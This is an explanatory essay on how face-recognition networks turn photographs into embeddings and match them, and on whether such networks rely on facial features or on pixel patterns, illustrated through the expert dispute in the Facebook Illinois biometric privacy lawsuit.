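# Whether face-recognition networks rely on facial features or on pixel patterns, and what interpretability can prove

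## How a face-recognition network matches two photographs

Face-recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. In a lawsuit over Facebook's photo-tagging feature, two experts read the same source code and disagreed about what the software analyses. Atif Hashmi, the expert for the users who sued, concluded that it extracts features like the eyes, nose, chin and mouth. Matthew Turk, Facebook's expert, held that it analyses all the pixels in the image rather than any "human-notable" facial features, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment Motions* (2018). Which expert was right, and whether anyone could prove it, depends on how the software gets from a photograph to a match.

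Current face-recognition software finds the face in a photograph, locates a few landmarks on it, such as the eye centres or the tip of the nose, and moves the face to a standard position. It then feeds the resulting small picture to a neural network, which outputs a list of numbers called an embedding. Facebook called this a "face signature". The software compares two embeddings to get a similarity score, then uses a threshold to turn the score into a yes or a no, a decision researchers call verification. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives typical sizes: a surveillance frame of about two million pixel values is reduced to a crop of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, then to one score. Photo tagging adds a search, in which the software compares a new embedding with many stored ones in the same way.

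### Finding the face and its landmarks

Many systems start with the detector from *RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a neural network separate from the one that recognises people. For an image of 640 × 640 pixels, it examines 102,300 candidate boxes. For each box it outputs the probability that the box holds a face, a correction to the box's edges, and the coordinates of five landmarks: the two eye centres, the nose tip and the two corners of the mouth. It learned to locate these landmarks from 84,600 training faces that the team marked by hand.

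At this stage the software locates the eyes, nose and mouth, as its designers intended. It usually uses their coordinates only to position the crop, and the recognition network then receives the crop's pixels without the coordinates.

### What alignment keeps and what it removes

Alignment is the step that brings the landmarks to standard positions. The customary crop measures 112 × 112 pixels, and a template gives a target position in it for each of the five landmarks. The software looks for the shift, rotation and uniform scaling that bring the detected landmarks closest to their targets. In the notation of *InsightTok* (2026), a point *u* of the photograph moves to

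$$T(u) = sRu + t$$

where *s* is the scale, *R* the rotation and *t* the shift. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) uses one such template for every recognition network in its benchmark and allows no shear, meaning no slanting of the picture. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) follows the same recipe with RetinaFace landmarks, and afterwards rescales the pixel values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

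A transform of this kind has only four adjustable quantities (one scale, one angle and two shifts), while five landmarks have ten coordinates. The software therefore cannot align all five landmarks exactly with the template unless the face has the same proportions as the template. The remaining misalignment reflects the proportions of the individual face, as well as expression, head pose and detector error.

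Uniform scaling changes distances but not their ratios. If the eyes are 90 pixels apart in a photograph and the mouth lies 100 pixels below them, halving the image gives 45 and 50, and the ratio stays at 0.9. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on face perception, describes a pipeline that aligns each face by just two points, placing the midpoint between the eyes at 35% of the image height and the centre of the mouth at 68%. Every face in the data then has the same distance from eyes to mouth, about 74 pixels in a crop of 224, so a network trained on these crops cannot use that distance to tell people apart. It could still use the ratio of eye separation to eye-mouth distance, which now varies only with eye separation.

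These proportions are measured in the picture, so they change when the head turns. The eyes move closer together in the image while the distance down to the mouth hardly changes, and no shift, in-plane rotation or uniform scaling can undo that. Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) noted this limit in *DeepFace*, the paper on Facebook's system, and added a second step. Their software located 67 points, fitted them to a generic three-dimensional head shape (an average of scans), divided the face into triangles and stretched each one until the face appeared frontal. Stretching the triangles separately can change the ratios between distances. Warping every face fully to the generic shape would give all faces the same shape and destroy information about identity, so the team added each face's own deviations from the generic shape back into the target positions. The amount of individual geometry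 that a frontal warp removes therefore depends on a correction of this sort, and knowing only that a system "frontalises" faces is not enough to determine it.

Alignment improves accuracy considerably. On a standard test of everyday photographs, Taigman and colleagues measured 87.9% correct decisions without alignment and 94.3% when the images were only shifted, rotated and scaled. Part of that gain is trivial, because an unaligned crop can cut off pieces of the face. Their full system reached 97.35%, but it combined several networks, so the further gain does not measure the effect of the frontal warp alone. An experiment in *RetinaFace* isolates the effect of alignment better. Deng and colleagues realigned all training and test images with their new detector and kept the recognition network's design and training objective the same. Accuracy on frontal-against-profile pairs rose from 98.37%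 to 99.49%, which removes more than two thirds of the errors, but on everyday photographs it rose only from 99.83% to 99.86%. Recognition networks evidently benefit when the eyes, nose and mouth are where they were in the training images, but these results don't show what the network computes from the pixels at those places.

### Inside the network

A colour crop of 112 × 112 pixels enters the network as 37,632 numbers, three for each pixel. Most face networks pass these numbers through many convolutional layers. Each layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel and often 3 × 3 in size, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the values under the kernel by the weights and adds the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the local pattern resembles the pattern in the weights. Each layer applies many kernels, and each kernel contributes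 one channel to the map.

The word "feature" is ambiguous here. In a feature map, it means any pattern that a kernel responds to, such as an edge or a bit of texture. A facial feature is a part of the face, such as an eye or a nose. A sentence like "the network learns features of the face image" can be true in the first sense whether or not the network learns facial features.

*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) lists the layer sizes of a face network built on ResNet, a widely used convolutional design. Its four blocks of layers produce maps of 56 × 56 positions with 64 channels, 28 × 28 with 128, 14 × 14 with 256 and 7 × 7 with 512. The maps get coarser because some layers move the kernel two positions at a time, a step length called the stride. A fully connected layer then computes 512 weighted sums, each over all 25,088 values of the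 final map, and these sums are the embedding.

Later experiments often turn on how much of the face one position in a feature map can depend on. This region of the input is its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the size by working backwards from a single output position, layer by layer:

$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

Here *r* is the width of the region, *k* the kernel width and *s* the stride. With three layers of kernel width 3 and stride 2, the region's width grows from 1 to 3, then 7, then 15, so one value in the third map depends on a region of 15 × 15 pixels. Two more such layers increase the width to 63. In a network with a hundred layers, the region covers the entire crop.

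The formula gives the outer limit of influence but not its distribution. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly like a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical area. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) traced which pixels drive single positions of the 7 × 7 map in face networks of different depths. In a 34-layer network, each position responded mainly to the area beneath it, but in 50- and 101-layer networks, positions in the top row drew on the middle of the face. The paper illustrates this with one profile photograph, which shows that the centre of influence can shift but not how often it does. This is enough to make a value's position in a deep feature map an unreliable guide to which part of the face influenced it.

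The last layer mixes all 49 positions, so every number in the embedding can depend on every pixel in the crop. The layout of the layers does not determine how strongly each number depends on any particular pixel.

### From two embeddings to a decision

The length of the embedding varies with the model. *CipherFace* (2025) lists 128 numbers for one version of the FaceNet model and 4,096 for VGG-Face, while 512 is common today. To compare two embeddings *A* and *B*, most systems compute the cosine of the angle between them:

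$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, suppose two embeddings have three numbers each, *A* = (1, 2, 2) and *B* = (2, 1, 2). The numerator is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both lengths are √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. Doubling every number in *B* would not change the similarity, because it depends only on the directions of the embeddings. For a third embedding, *C* = (2, −2, 1), the numerator with *A* is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the angle is 90 degrees.

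The system's operator, not the network, sets the threshold. Lowering it makes the system accept more genuine pairs (two images of the same person) but also more impostor pairs (images of two different people). *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which describes a system for finding missing people in crowds, sets the threshold at 0.72, an angle of about 44 degrees. In a test on 200 labelled pairs, 93% of the matches the system declared were correct, and it found 81% of the genuine pairs. Two hundred pairs are far too few to estimate the rate of rare false matches. The benchmark IJB-C, by comparison, contains about 15.6 million impostor comparisons. On that benchmark, the ArcFace network of Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) accepted 95.6% of genuine comparisons at a threshold that accepted one impostor comparison in 10,000.

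### How training sets the weights

Nobody writes the kernels by hand. The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the embeddings of one person's photographs point in similar directions and those of different people point apart. In *ArcFace*, Deng and colleagues trained their strongest networks on 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. During training the network has an extra layer that holds one list of 512 numbers per person, a kind of centre for that person's photographs. For each photograph the software computes the angle θ<sub>y</sub> between its embedding and the right person's centre, and the angles θ<sub>j</sub> to all the other centres. It then computes a penalty, the loss:

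$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches zero, when the embedding is near its own centre and far from the rest. The scale *s* is 64. The margin *m* is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, and it makes the task harder. Without the margin, an embedding 60 degrees from its own centre would contribute 64 × cos 60° = 32. With it, the angle in the formula becomes nearly 89 degrees and the contribution drops to about 1.5, so the loss stays high until the embedding moves much closer.

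For every weight, the software calculates whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Deng and colleagues repeated this 180,000 times on their large dataset, using 512 images each time. Angles between embeddings and their own centres fell from around 90 degrees to around 30. The team then discarded the centres and kept the network, which can embed photographs of people who were not in the training data. When a smaller version, trained on about 10,000 people, embedded photographs of new people, they were on average 28 degrees from their own centre, with the nearest other person's centre 67 degrees away.

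No term in the formula refers to an eye, a nose or a distance, and the labels only mark which photographs show the same person. The designers choose the training images, the layers, the loss and the alignment template, and the training procedure finds the weights. Any regularity in the crops that separates the people in the training set will lower the loss, whether it is the shape of a nose, the texture of skin or a pattern without a name. Training by identity therefore allows the network to use facial features but does not require it to.

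The individual numbers in an embedding have no agreed meaning, so a programmer can't look up what one stands for. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared embeddings from one network directly with embeddings from another. The chance that a genuine pair scored higher than an impostor pair was about 0.50, no better than chance. After the researchers fitted a simple mapping from one network's numbers to the other's, it rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, depending on the dataset. Different networks seem to arrange faces in rather similar ways, but the seventeenth number in one network's embedding doesn't correspond to the seventeenth number in another's.

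### The usual test sets

Most experiments on these networks report accuracy on the same few collections of photographs. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) contains 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people, mostly celebrities. In the standard test, the network decides whether each of 6,000 pairs of photographs shows the same person. Half of them do, so guessing yields 50%. Taigman and colleagues put human accuracy on cropped LFW faces at 97.5%. The best ArcFace network scored 99.83% in 2018, or about ten wrong pairs, so LFW can no longer separate good networks from each other. It is still useful for testing how altering the images affects a network, because a large drop in accuracy is easy to notice.

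CFP-FP pairs frontal photographs with profile views, using 7,000 images of 500 people. In the profile views, the head is turned by more than 60 degrees and only one side of the face is visible, so shifting, rotating and scaling cannot make the two pictures line up. AgeDB-30 and CALFW test pairs with large age gaps, and CPLFW tests pairs with different poses. Deng and colleagues found that the angles between genuine pairs are wider on sets with pose or age gaps than on LFW, and that the best threshold changes accordingly. A threshold tuned on everyday photographs will therefore reject more genuine pairs when one picture shows a profile.

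## What it means to rely on facial features or on pixels

We can't tell from how a network was trained whether it uses facial features, so we have to examine the trained network. To do that, we need to define "rely on" and "pixels" precisely. Under some definitions, Hashmi and Turk could both have been right about Facebook's software.

### Four ways to rely on a feature

Take the distance between the eyes. A system can rely on it in at least four ways, which the rest of the discussion calls by these names:

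- Named: the source code refers to the feature, for instance in a variable that holds the position of an eye.
- Decodable: a probe, a small model trained for the purpose, can read the feature from the network's internal activations.
- Used: the network's output changes when the feature changes.
- Needed: the system could not do its job without the feature.

Facebook's code named several facial features. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the alignment step began by detecting six points at the eye centres, the nose tip and the mouth. But code may name a feature in order to remove it. For example, a pipeline that scales every face to the same distance from eyes to mouth has to locate both first. After the scaling, a probe could at best guess the original distance from side effects such as blur, so the distance is hardly decodable even though the code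 names it.

A decodable feature may also not affect the decision. Suppose a network turned one face into the vector (1, 2, 2), and the same face with the eyes further apart into (2, 4, 4). The vector's length goes from 3 to 6, so a probe could recover the eye distance from it. But cosine similarity depends only on the vector's direction, which hasn't changed, so the system reaches the same decision.

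A face-recognition system can use a feature it does not need. Kanade (1973), in *Picture Processing System by Computer Complex and Recognition of Human Faces*, described a program that measured sixteen proportions of each face. With all sixteen, it correctly identified at most 10 of 20 people. When Kanade dropped the three measurements that were worst at picking out a second photograph of the same person, the best score rose to 15. The program had still used those three measurements, since they had influenced the comparison.

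Whether a feature is needed also depends on the system and on the other information available to it. Kanade's program had to find the eyes to compute its proportions. It located the landmarks correctly in only 2 of 77 faces with glasses, mostly because it couldn't locate the eyes. Other programs don't need such measurements. *Face recognition* (Brunelli and Poggio, 1993) compared a program that measured features such as nose width and chin shape with one that matched patches of grey levels against stored templates. The measurements gave about 90% correct recognition and the templates gave 100%. If a network can identify someone from either the eyes or the mouth, hiding one of them may not make recognition worse, even though the network uses both when both are visible.

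These four meanings are not successive levels. A network can use the distance between the eyes even if no line of its code names an eye. This possibility is the interesting one for networks trained only on identity labels.

The definition of "used" has a weakness, though, because moving the eyes in a photograph changes its pixels, and nearly any code computed from the picture will then change too. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) checked for this in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*. They altered the spacing of features in photographs of 48 women, or swapped in another woman's eyes or mouth. They then measured how much this changed the embeddings of two networks and a plain list of the picture's pixel values. The list changed as well, although producing it involves no analysis of eyes or mouths. Evidence that a network uses a feature should therefore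 show that its output changes more when the feature is altered than after an equally large pixel change that leaves the feature alone.

### Three meanings of "raw pixels"

In the weakest sense, a system works on raw pixels if its input consists of pixels. Every system that recognises faces in digital photographs does this, including Kanade's. His scanner turned each photograph into a grid of 140 × 208 points with 32 possible grey levels, and his program did arithmetic on the whole grid to find and measure facial features such as the nose, mouth and eyes. Software that analyses all the pixels in an image therefore may or may not rely on facial features.

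A much stronger claim is that the code depends on exact pixel values, as a file hash does. A file hash is a short code that software computes from a file to check whether a copy is identical. If one pixel changes by one grey level, a modern hash such as SHA-256 changes in about half of its 256 bits, just as it would for a completely different picture. Two separate photographs of a person never have identical pixels, so a network that worked this way would match a photograph only with exact copies of itself. Networks that judge more than 99% of LFW pairs correctly evidently don't work this way. They could still be sensitive to some fine pixel changes that people can't see, which is a weaker claim that experiments can test.

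In the remaining sense, the network uses learned patterns that no person would name, such as a particular combination of faint brightness gradients across the forehead and one cheek. This is the most charitable reading of Turk's position, because he held that the software learned for itself which aspects of the pixel values were useful. The claim is demanding because the features that people can name include much more than distances. A Bell Labs system of 1971 described faces by up to 21 features that people judged by eye, including shade of hair, length of ears and thickness of lips. A pattern counts as unnamed only if it matches nothing on a list like that and nothing else that people would notice.

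Dependence on exact values and dependence on unnamed patterns both compete with reliance on facial features. Having pixels as input does not.

### Reference systems

Three kinds of system, all simple enough to understand completely, make these meanings more concrete.

Kanade's program comes closest to what people imagine when they hear that a computer measures a face. It first turned the photograph into a picture made of lines and searched it in a fixed order for the sides of the face, the nose, mouth and chin, and the eyes. When a step failed, the program went back and tried an earlier step again. It then scanned the areas around the eyes, nose and mouth again at higher resolution to find the eye corners, the nostrils and the corners of the mouth. From these points it computed sixteen numbers, all of them angles or ratios of distances or areas, so that the size of the picture would not matter.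 One of them was the distance between the eye centres divided by another distance on the same face. To put the sixteen numbers on a common scale, the program converted each measurement *x* into

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - m_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where *m* is the average of that measurement over all the photographs and *σ* is its standard deviation. If a ratio averaged 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.03, for example, a face with a ratio of 0.48 would get the value 1. The program then compared each new photograph with one reference photograph per person, taken a month apart from it, and chose the person whose values differed least. The best score of 15 out of 20 was no lower than the best score Kanade got when he measured the photographs by hand. The computer's errors in finding landmarks were therefore probably not the main limit.

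The method that Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, proposed has no step that finds an eye or measures a distance. It treats a picture as one long list of pixel values, so a picture of 256 × 256 pixels becomes 65,536 numbers. From a set of training faces, the method computes the average face and then the patterns of deviation from it that account for most of the variation among the faces. Each pattern is itself a picture, and looks like a ghostly face, hence the name "eigenface" (from "eigenvector", the mathematical term for such a pattern). The system describes a new face by one weight per eigenface:

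$$\omega_k = u_k^{T}(\Gamma - \Psi)$$

Here Γ is the new picture, Ψ the average face and *u* the eigenface. The system subtracts the average face from the picture, multiplies the result by the eigenface pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. Suppose pictures had only four pixels, the average face was (100, 100, 100, 100) and the eigenface was (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). A face with the values (110, 106, 98, 94) deviates from the average by (10, 6, −2, −6), so its weight is 5 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 12. Changing one pixel by one grey level would change the weight by only 0.5. The weights depend on every pixel, but they are not as sensitive to exact values as a hash is.

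Turk and Pentland pointed out that eigenfaces need not correspond to eyes, ears or noses, but that an eigenface departs from plain grey wherever some facial feature differs among the training faces. Eigenfaces thus depend on facial features we can name, even though the patterns themselves have no names. In the main experiment, the system described each face with seven weights and had to choose among sixteen people. It was right about 96% of the time when the lighting differed from the training pictures, 85% when the head was tilted sideways, and 64% when the face was a different size. These figures don't measure recognition from the face alone, because the system also used the background, which made up a significant part of the images.

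Facebook's expert was also called Matthew Turk. He may well be the same person, but the court's order doesn't give his affiliation or publications.

Unlike a file hash, a perceptual hash is designed to stay similar when a picture changes slightly. One simple version, the average hash, shrinks the picture to 8 × 8 grey cells and writes a 1 for each cell that is brighter than the average of all the cells and a 0 for the rest. Two pictures match if few of the 64 bits differ. In a crop of 112 × 112 pixels, each cell is the average of 196 pixels. Random noise that changes individual pixels by about 5 grey levels therefore changes a cell by only about 5/√196, or 0.36, which will rarely flip a bit.

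The table shows how each system should respond to four changes. The percentages and counts come from the original experiments, and the other entries follow from how the systems work.

| Change | Measured proportions (1973) | Eigenfaces (1991) | Average hash | File hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes slightly further apart | Ratios that include the eye distance change, others stay the same | Any of the weights can change (not tested) | Few bits change, or none | Changes completely |
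| Different light | Ratios stay the same if the program still finds the landmarks, but shadows often mislead it | Weights change, but 96% of answers were correct | No bits change if all pixels brighten equally, many may change if the light comes from one side | Changes completely |
| Head turned to one side | Ratios of widths to heights change; landmarks correct in 63 of 79 slightly turned or tilted faces | Weights change, so the designers planned separate weights for frontal, 45-degree and profile views (only sideways tilt tested) | Many bits change | Changes completely |
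| Faint noise | Ratios stay about the same; noise did no harm in the one example shown | Weights change very little (not tested) | Few bits change, or none | Changes completely |

Several rows are less informative than they look. A network whose output survives noise and moderate changes of light behaves like the program that measures proportions, but also like the average hash, which contains no knowledge of faces. This robustness therefore rules out dependence on exact pixel values and little else. Failure on turned heads is not evidence against reliance on facial features, because turning the head also changes the measured proportions.

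Moving the eyes is more useful, but the result needs careful interpretation because the measured ratios and the eigenface weights both change. A 5% increase in the distance between the eyes is the same whether the eyes are dark or pale, but the resulting change in an eigenface weight depends on how strongly the eyes stand out from the skin around them. Doubling that contrast doubles the change in the pixels, so the change in the weight doubles too. An experimenter who varies both spacing and contrast can therefore distinguish a system that responds to eye distance from one that responds to the pixels around the eyes. The same reasoning applies to light, eye colour and expression. If an output changes with spacing, each of these other factors that doesn't affect it strengthens the case that it depends on the spacing itself.

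### A distance without a unit of its own

The definitions should also give sensible answers in awkward cases. Suppose that a network computes the eye distance, but no single unit (one of the values inside the network) stands for it. Let *d* be the eye distance in pixels and *b* the brightness of the skin on some scale, and let two units compute

$$h_1 = d + b, \qquad h_2 = d - b$$

For a face with *d* = 40 and *b* = 10, the two units are 50 and 30. If the eyes are 4 pixels further apart, the units are 54 and 34. If the skin is 4 steps brighter instead, they are 54 and 26. The first unit is 54 in both cases, so someone who watched only that unit could not tell wide-set eyes from bright skin. But half the sum of the two units is always *d*, so a probe with access to both can read the distance without error.

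The eye distance can be decoded from the two units, but whether the network uses it depends on the next layer. If that layer adds the two units, it gets 2*d* and passes the distance on. If it subtracts one from the other, it gets 2*b* and the distance cancels.

A network that computes the distance between the eyes across many units relies on that distance if the result affects its output. An engineer who inspected the units one at a time would still find none that measures it, and a programmer who searched the source code wouldn't find one either. The absence of a dedicated unit is therefore weak evidence against reliance on a feature. Turk and Pentland complained in 1991 that neural-network methods tended to hide much of the relevant information in the weights, which made parts of those methods hard to evaluate.

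Real networks are more complicated than this example because they combine hundreds of values and do more than add and subtract them. This makes a distributed measurement harder to find, but does not change what counts as one.

### Texture on the nose

The other awkward case is a network that distinguishes people partly by the fine texture of the skin on the nose. Covering the nose changes the embedding, but making the nose longer or broader without changing its texture barely affects the embedding, so it is unclear whether the network relies on the nose.

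The network in this example relies on the pixels in the nose area but not on the nose's shape. Most everyday descriptions of face recognition don't distinguish between the two. "The software uses the eyes, nose and mouth" may mean that the output depends on the pixels in those areas, or that it depends on properties people would recognise, such as the width of the nose. Only the first meaning fits this network, so Hashmi could cite it as a system that extracts information from the nose, and Turk could cite it as one that uses a pattern no person would name.

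Knowing which part of a face affects a network's output doesn't show which property of that part the network uses. Hiding the nose removes its shape, its texture and its distance from the mouth together. To separate these properties, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others fixed, for instance by changing the nose's skin texture but not its outline. The distance from nose to mouth is even harder to identify from location, because no single pixel contains it. A network that used only this distance would respond to changes at the nose and at the mouth, as would a network that used the appearance of both.

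The line between patterns with names and patterns without them is also blurry. A mole on the nose is a matter of skin texture, and people notice it at once. Hardly anyone notices the arrangement of pores, though a dermatologist might be able to describe it. "Human-notable" has no fixed boundary unless someone states which people are looking and how closely they may look. An expert who uses the phrase should say whether it includes a visible mole, and whether it includes a measurement that people could make with a ruler but would never make by eye.

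### Whether the choice is a false one

One might object that asking whether a system relies on facial features or on pixels has no real content, like asking whether a reader relies on words or on ink. Eyes, noses and mouths in a photograph consist of pixels, so a system that uses the eyes must use the pixels that depict them, and a system that uses all the pixels also uses those of the eyes.

The objection succeeds against the weakest sense of "raw pixels". Kanade's program took in only pixels and used them to measure faces. If "analyses all the pixels" describes only the input, Turk's statement is true and does not contradict Hashmi's. But Turk also said that the software does not analyse any particular human-notable features, and no fact about the input can establish that.

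The objection fails against the stronger senses, because a system can depend on some properties of the pixels and not on others. For example, every recording of a song consists of changes in air pressure, but one program might identify songs by melody and another by matching an exact recording. Only the first would recognise the song when a different singer performs it in another key. Similarly, the reference systems all start from the same pixels but respond differently when the eyes move or noise is added, so claims about what a system relies on can lead to different predictions, which makes them different claims whatever the features consist of.

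The objection is still partly right, because a network can rely on both features and patterns. It may respond to the spacing of the eyes and also to skin texture that nobody could describe. It may also combine patterns that have no names individually into a measure of a recognizable feature, as with the two units that jointly encode eye distance. Turk's claim could then be true of each pattern but false of the network as a whole.

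The two positions also need different amounts of evidence. An experiment showing that a network's output follows eye distance across changes of light and contrast would refute the claim that the network uses no feature that people notice, though it would not show that the network relies mainly on such features. Supporting the claim that it uses none takes much more evidence, because an experimenter who finds no effect of eye distance still has to test the shape of the nose, the thickness of the lips and everything else that people notice about a face.

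## What source code and expert opinion can show

The two sides based their competing claims about Facebook's software on source code, a research paper, company emails and the opinions of Hashmi and Turk. An experiment could have tested these claims, but neither side is known to have run one.

### The evidence in the Facebook case

The case began in April 2015 with a class-action complaint on behalf of people in Illinois, according to *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the law firms that sued. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to notify people and get their consent before collecting a "scan of face geometry". The law doesn't count photographs as biometric data, so much of the case depended on what Facebook's software did with the photographs.

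Facebook and the users suing it both asked for a ruling without a trial, which a judge may give only if there is no genuine dispute about an important fact. On 14 May 2018, Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused. He found that the parties had "no serious disagreement about the literal text" of the source code but strongly disagreed about how the software processes faces. The users' lawyers argued that it uses regions of the face to process, characterise and finally recognise an image. Facebook answered that the software does not explicitly depend on facial features and learns for itself how to tell faces apart, using "unknown criteria" that have worked in the past.

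The users' lawyers relied heavily on the *DeepFace* paper. Donato quoted its account of the six landmarks and two passages about later steps. One describes alignment as fixing the location of each facial region "at the pixel level". The other describes the next step, representation, as capturing correlations between distant parts of the face, such as the position and shape of the eyes and of the mouth.

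Facebook accepted the paper as a description of its technology and pointed to no specific differences. But in an October 2016 deposition, excerpts of which Facebook (2018) attached to its brief against class certification, Yaniv Taigman had testified that the paper did not accurately reflect how recognition worked at Facebook. His example was that the paper deals with deciding whether two images show the same person, a task of some interest to researchers. He did confirm that Facebook created face signatures with the same sequence of detection, alignment, representation and classification. The paper is therefore good evidence of the general design of Facebook's software and weaker evidence of its details.

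The users' lawyers also produced internal emails suggesting that Facebook knew it was collecting what people normally call biometric data. In one email from April 2013, an employee described a stored template as a mathematical representation of the user's "face print". The way employees talked about the data may be evidence of what the company knew, but it doesn't show how the network computed the templates, because an employee could call any identifying list of numbers a face print.

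Donato left the question to a jury. He rejected Facebook's argument that a scan of face geometry must expressly measure distances, but he did not decide which expert was right. At summary judgment, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion and ask only whether a reasonable jury could agree with that side. The case settled for $650 million before trial.

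### From landmarks to features

The opinions that Donato quoted from Hashmi form an argument in four steps:

1. The alignment step locates landmarks, including the eyes, nose, mouth and chin.
2. The software uses these landmarks to reconstruct the face in a frontal position.
3. The representation step, which is the work of the recognition network, progressively extracts complex features like the eyes, nose, chin and mouth.
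4. The resulting numbers represent the landmarks or features in the image.

Anyone who reads the code can check the first two steps. The third is about what the trained network computes, and it doesn't follow from the others. For example, software that reads paper forms may look for printed marks in the corners of the page, use them to straighten the scan, and then read the handwriting. The marks affect the result, because misplacing one would tilt the text, but the software doesn't use them to recognise letters.

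The analogy is imperfect because the eyes, unlike the corner marks, help with the task, and they are still in the crop the network receives. Alignment also makes them easier to use. If the left eye always falls on roughly the same pixels, the network's last layer, which has separate weights for each position, can treat values from that position as information about left eyes. This makes it more likely that the network uses the eyes. However, alignment also makes the skin texture next to the eye easier to use in the same way, and some kinds of alignment remove certain distances between landmarks.

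Hashmi's third step gets more support from general knowledge about deep networks than from the landmarks. Researchers often describe these networks as responding to edges in the early layers and to parts of objects in the later ones, which resembles "progressively" extracting eyes and noses. Training also favours whatever separates people from each other, and eyes, noses and mouths probably help with that. These are good reasons to expect the network to respond to those areas, but they apply to any face network and don't depend on Facebook's code. They also don't show whether the network uses the shape of the nose or only its skin texture.

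The code does prove one version of Hashmi's claim. Facebook's software analyses the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth before the recognition network runs, whatever that network does. The system as a whole uses these positions, because moving a detected eye centre would change the crop and, in all likelihood, the face signature computed from it.

The fourth step, that the signature itself represents facial features, is a stronger claim and so depends on the third. In a later case, a federal appeals court wrote the opposite, that face signatures reveal neither facial features nor the distances between them, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024). This is also a claim about what the network's output contains, which reading the code cannot establish.

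### From pixels to no features

Turk's argument, put together from the passages that Donato quoted, has five steps:

1. The technology analyses all the pixels in a face image.
2. Through trial and error in training, it learned which features of the pixel values are most useful for distinguishing faces.
3. It does not explicitly detect human-notable facial features.
4. It would still calculate a face signature from an image of something other than a face.
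5. It therefore does not analyse any particular human-notable features.

The first step is true of the recognition network in the sense that every pixel of the crop enters the calculation, but this doesn't show how much each pixel affects the result.

The third step is false if "the technology" means the whole system, because the alignment step explicitly detects eye centres. It is plausible if the term means only the network, since nobody writes an eye detector into a network that learns from identity labels. Donato replaced Turk's own term with a word in brackets, and the quotation doesn't show which Turk meant.

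Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a network can use a feature that its code never names. Turk's second step counts somewhat against his conclusion. If training picks out whatever is most useful for telling faces apart, and the shapes of eyes and noses are useful for that, the network has probably learned something about them. Facebook's mention of "unknown criteria" doesn't support the conclusion either, because someone who doesn't know the criteria can't rule out that the eyes are among them. Turk's claim is easier to defend if he meant only that nobody designed the network to look for particular features, but that wouldn't show what the network learned to do.

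The source code is enough to show that a face-recognition network will produce a signature even for an image without a face. The network performs a fixed series of multiplications and additions, which work on any grid of numbers of the right size. This doesn't show that the network ignores facial features when the image does contain a face, just as a ruler's ability to measure a table doesn't show that it can't measure a child's height.

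Turk's point does rule out a system like Kanade's program, which had to find the nose, mouth and eyes before it could measure a face. That program would have had trouble with a picture of a table, but a network that returns a signature for the table evidently doesn't need to find a nose first. This supports the third step, that the network contains no explicit detection, but not the inference from that step to the conclusion. In normal use, Facebook's software also checked whether a photograph contained a face before passing it to the network, so few tables would have reached it.

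### One program, two sets of weights

A toy example shows why the experts could agree on the code and still disagree about what the software does. Suppose a program receives a row of eight brightness values, taken at eye level from an aligned face. Skin has the value 100 and an eye has the value 20. The program multiplies each value *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_8x_8$$

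This formula is the whole source code. The weights are in a separate file, and two rounds of training on different photographs have produced two versions of that file:

- Set A: (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0)
- Set B: (0, 0, 0, 10, −10, 0, 0, 0)

A face with close-set eyes might have the values (100, 100, 20, 100, 100, 20, 100, 100). With set A, the output is −100 + 20 + 20 − 100 = −160. With set B, it is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The table gives the outputs for this face and three other inputs.

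| Input | Output with set A | Output with set B |
|---|---|---|
| Close-set eyes, at the third and sixth pixels | −160 | 0 |
| Wide-set eyes, at the second and seventh pixels | 160 | 0 |
| Close-set eyes, with the fourth pixel at 97 instead of 100 | −160 | −30 |
| A brick wall with the values 60, 90, 70, 80, 50, 90, 60, 70 | 10 | 300 |

With set A, the program distinguishes people by the distance between their eyes, although it does this by responding to where the dark pixels are, so paler eyes would also change the output. With set B, it ignores the eyes and responds to a difference in brightness across the bridge of the nose that hardly anyone would notice. Hashmi would be right about the first version and Turk about the second.

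By reading the code, the experts could have confirmed only facts that are true of both versions, so those facts cannot show which version is running. In both, the software has aligned the face by its landmarks, all eight pixels enter the calculation, no line of code refers to an eye, and a brick wall gets a score.

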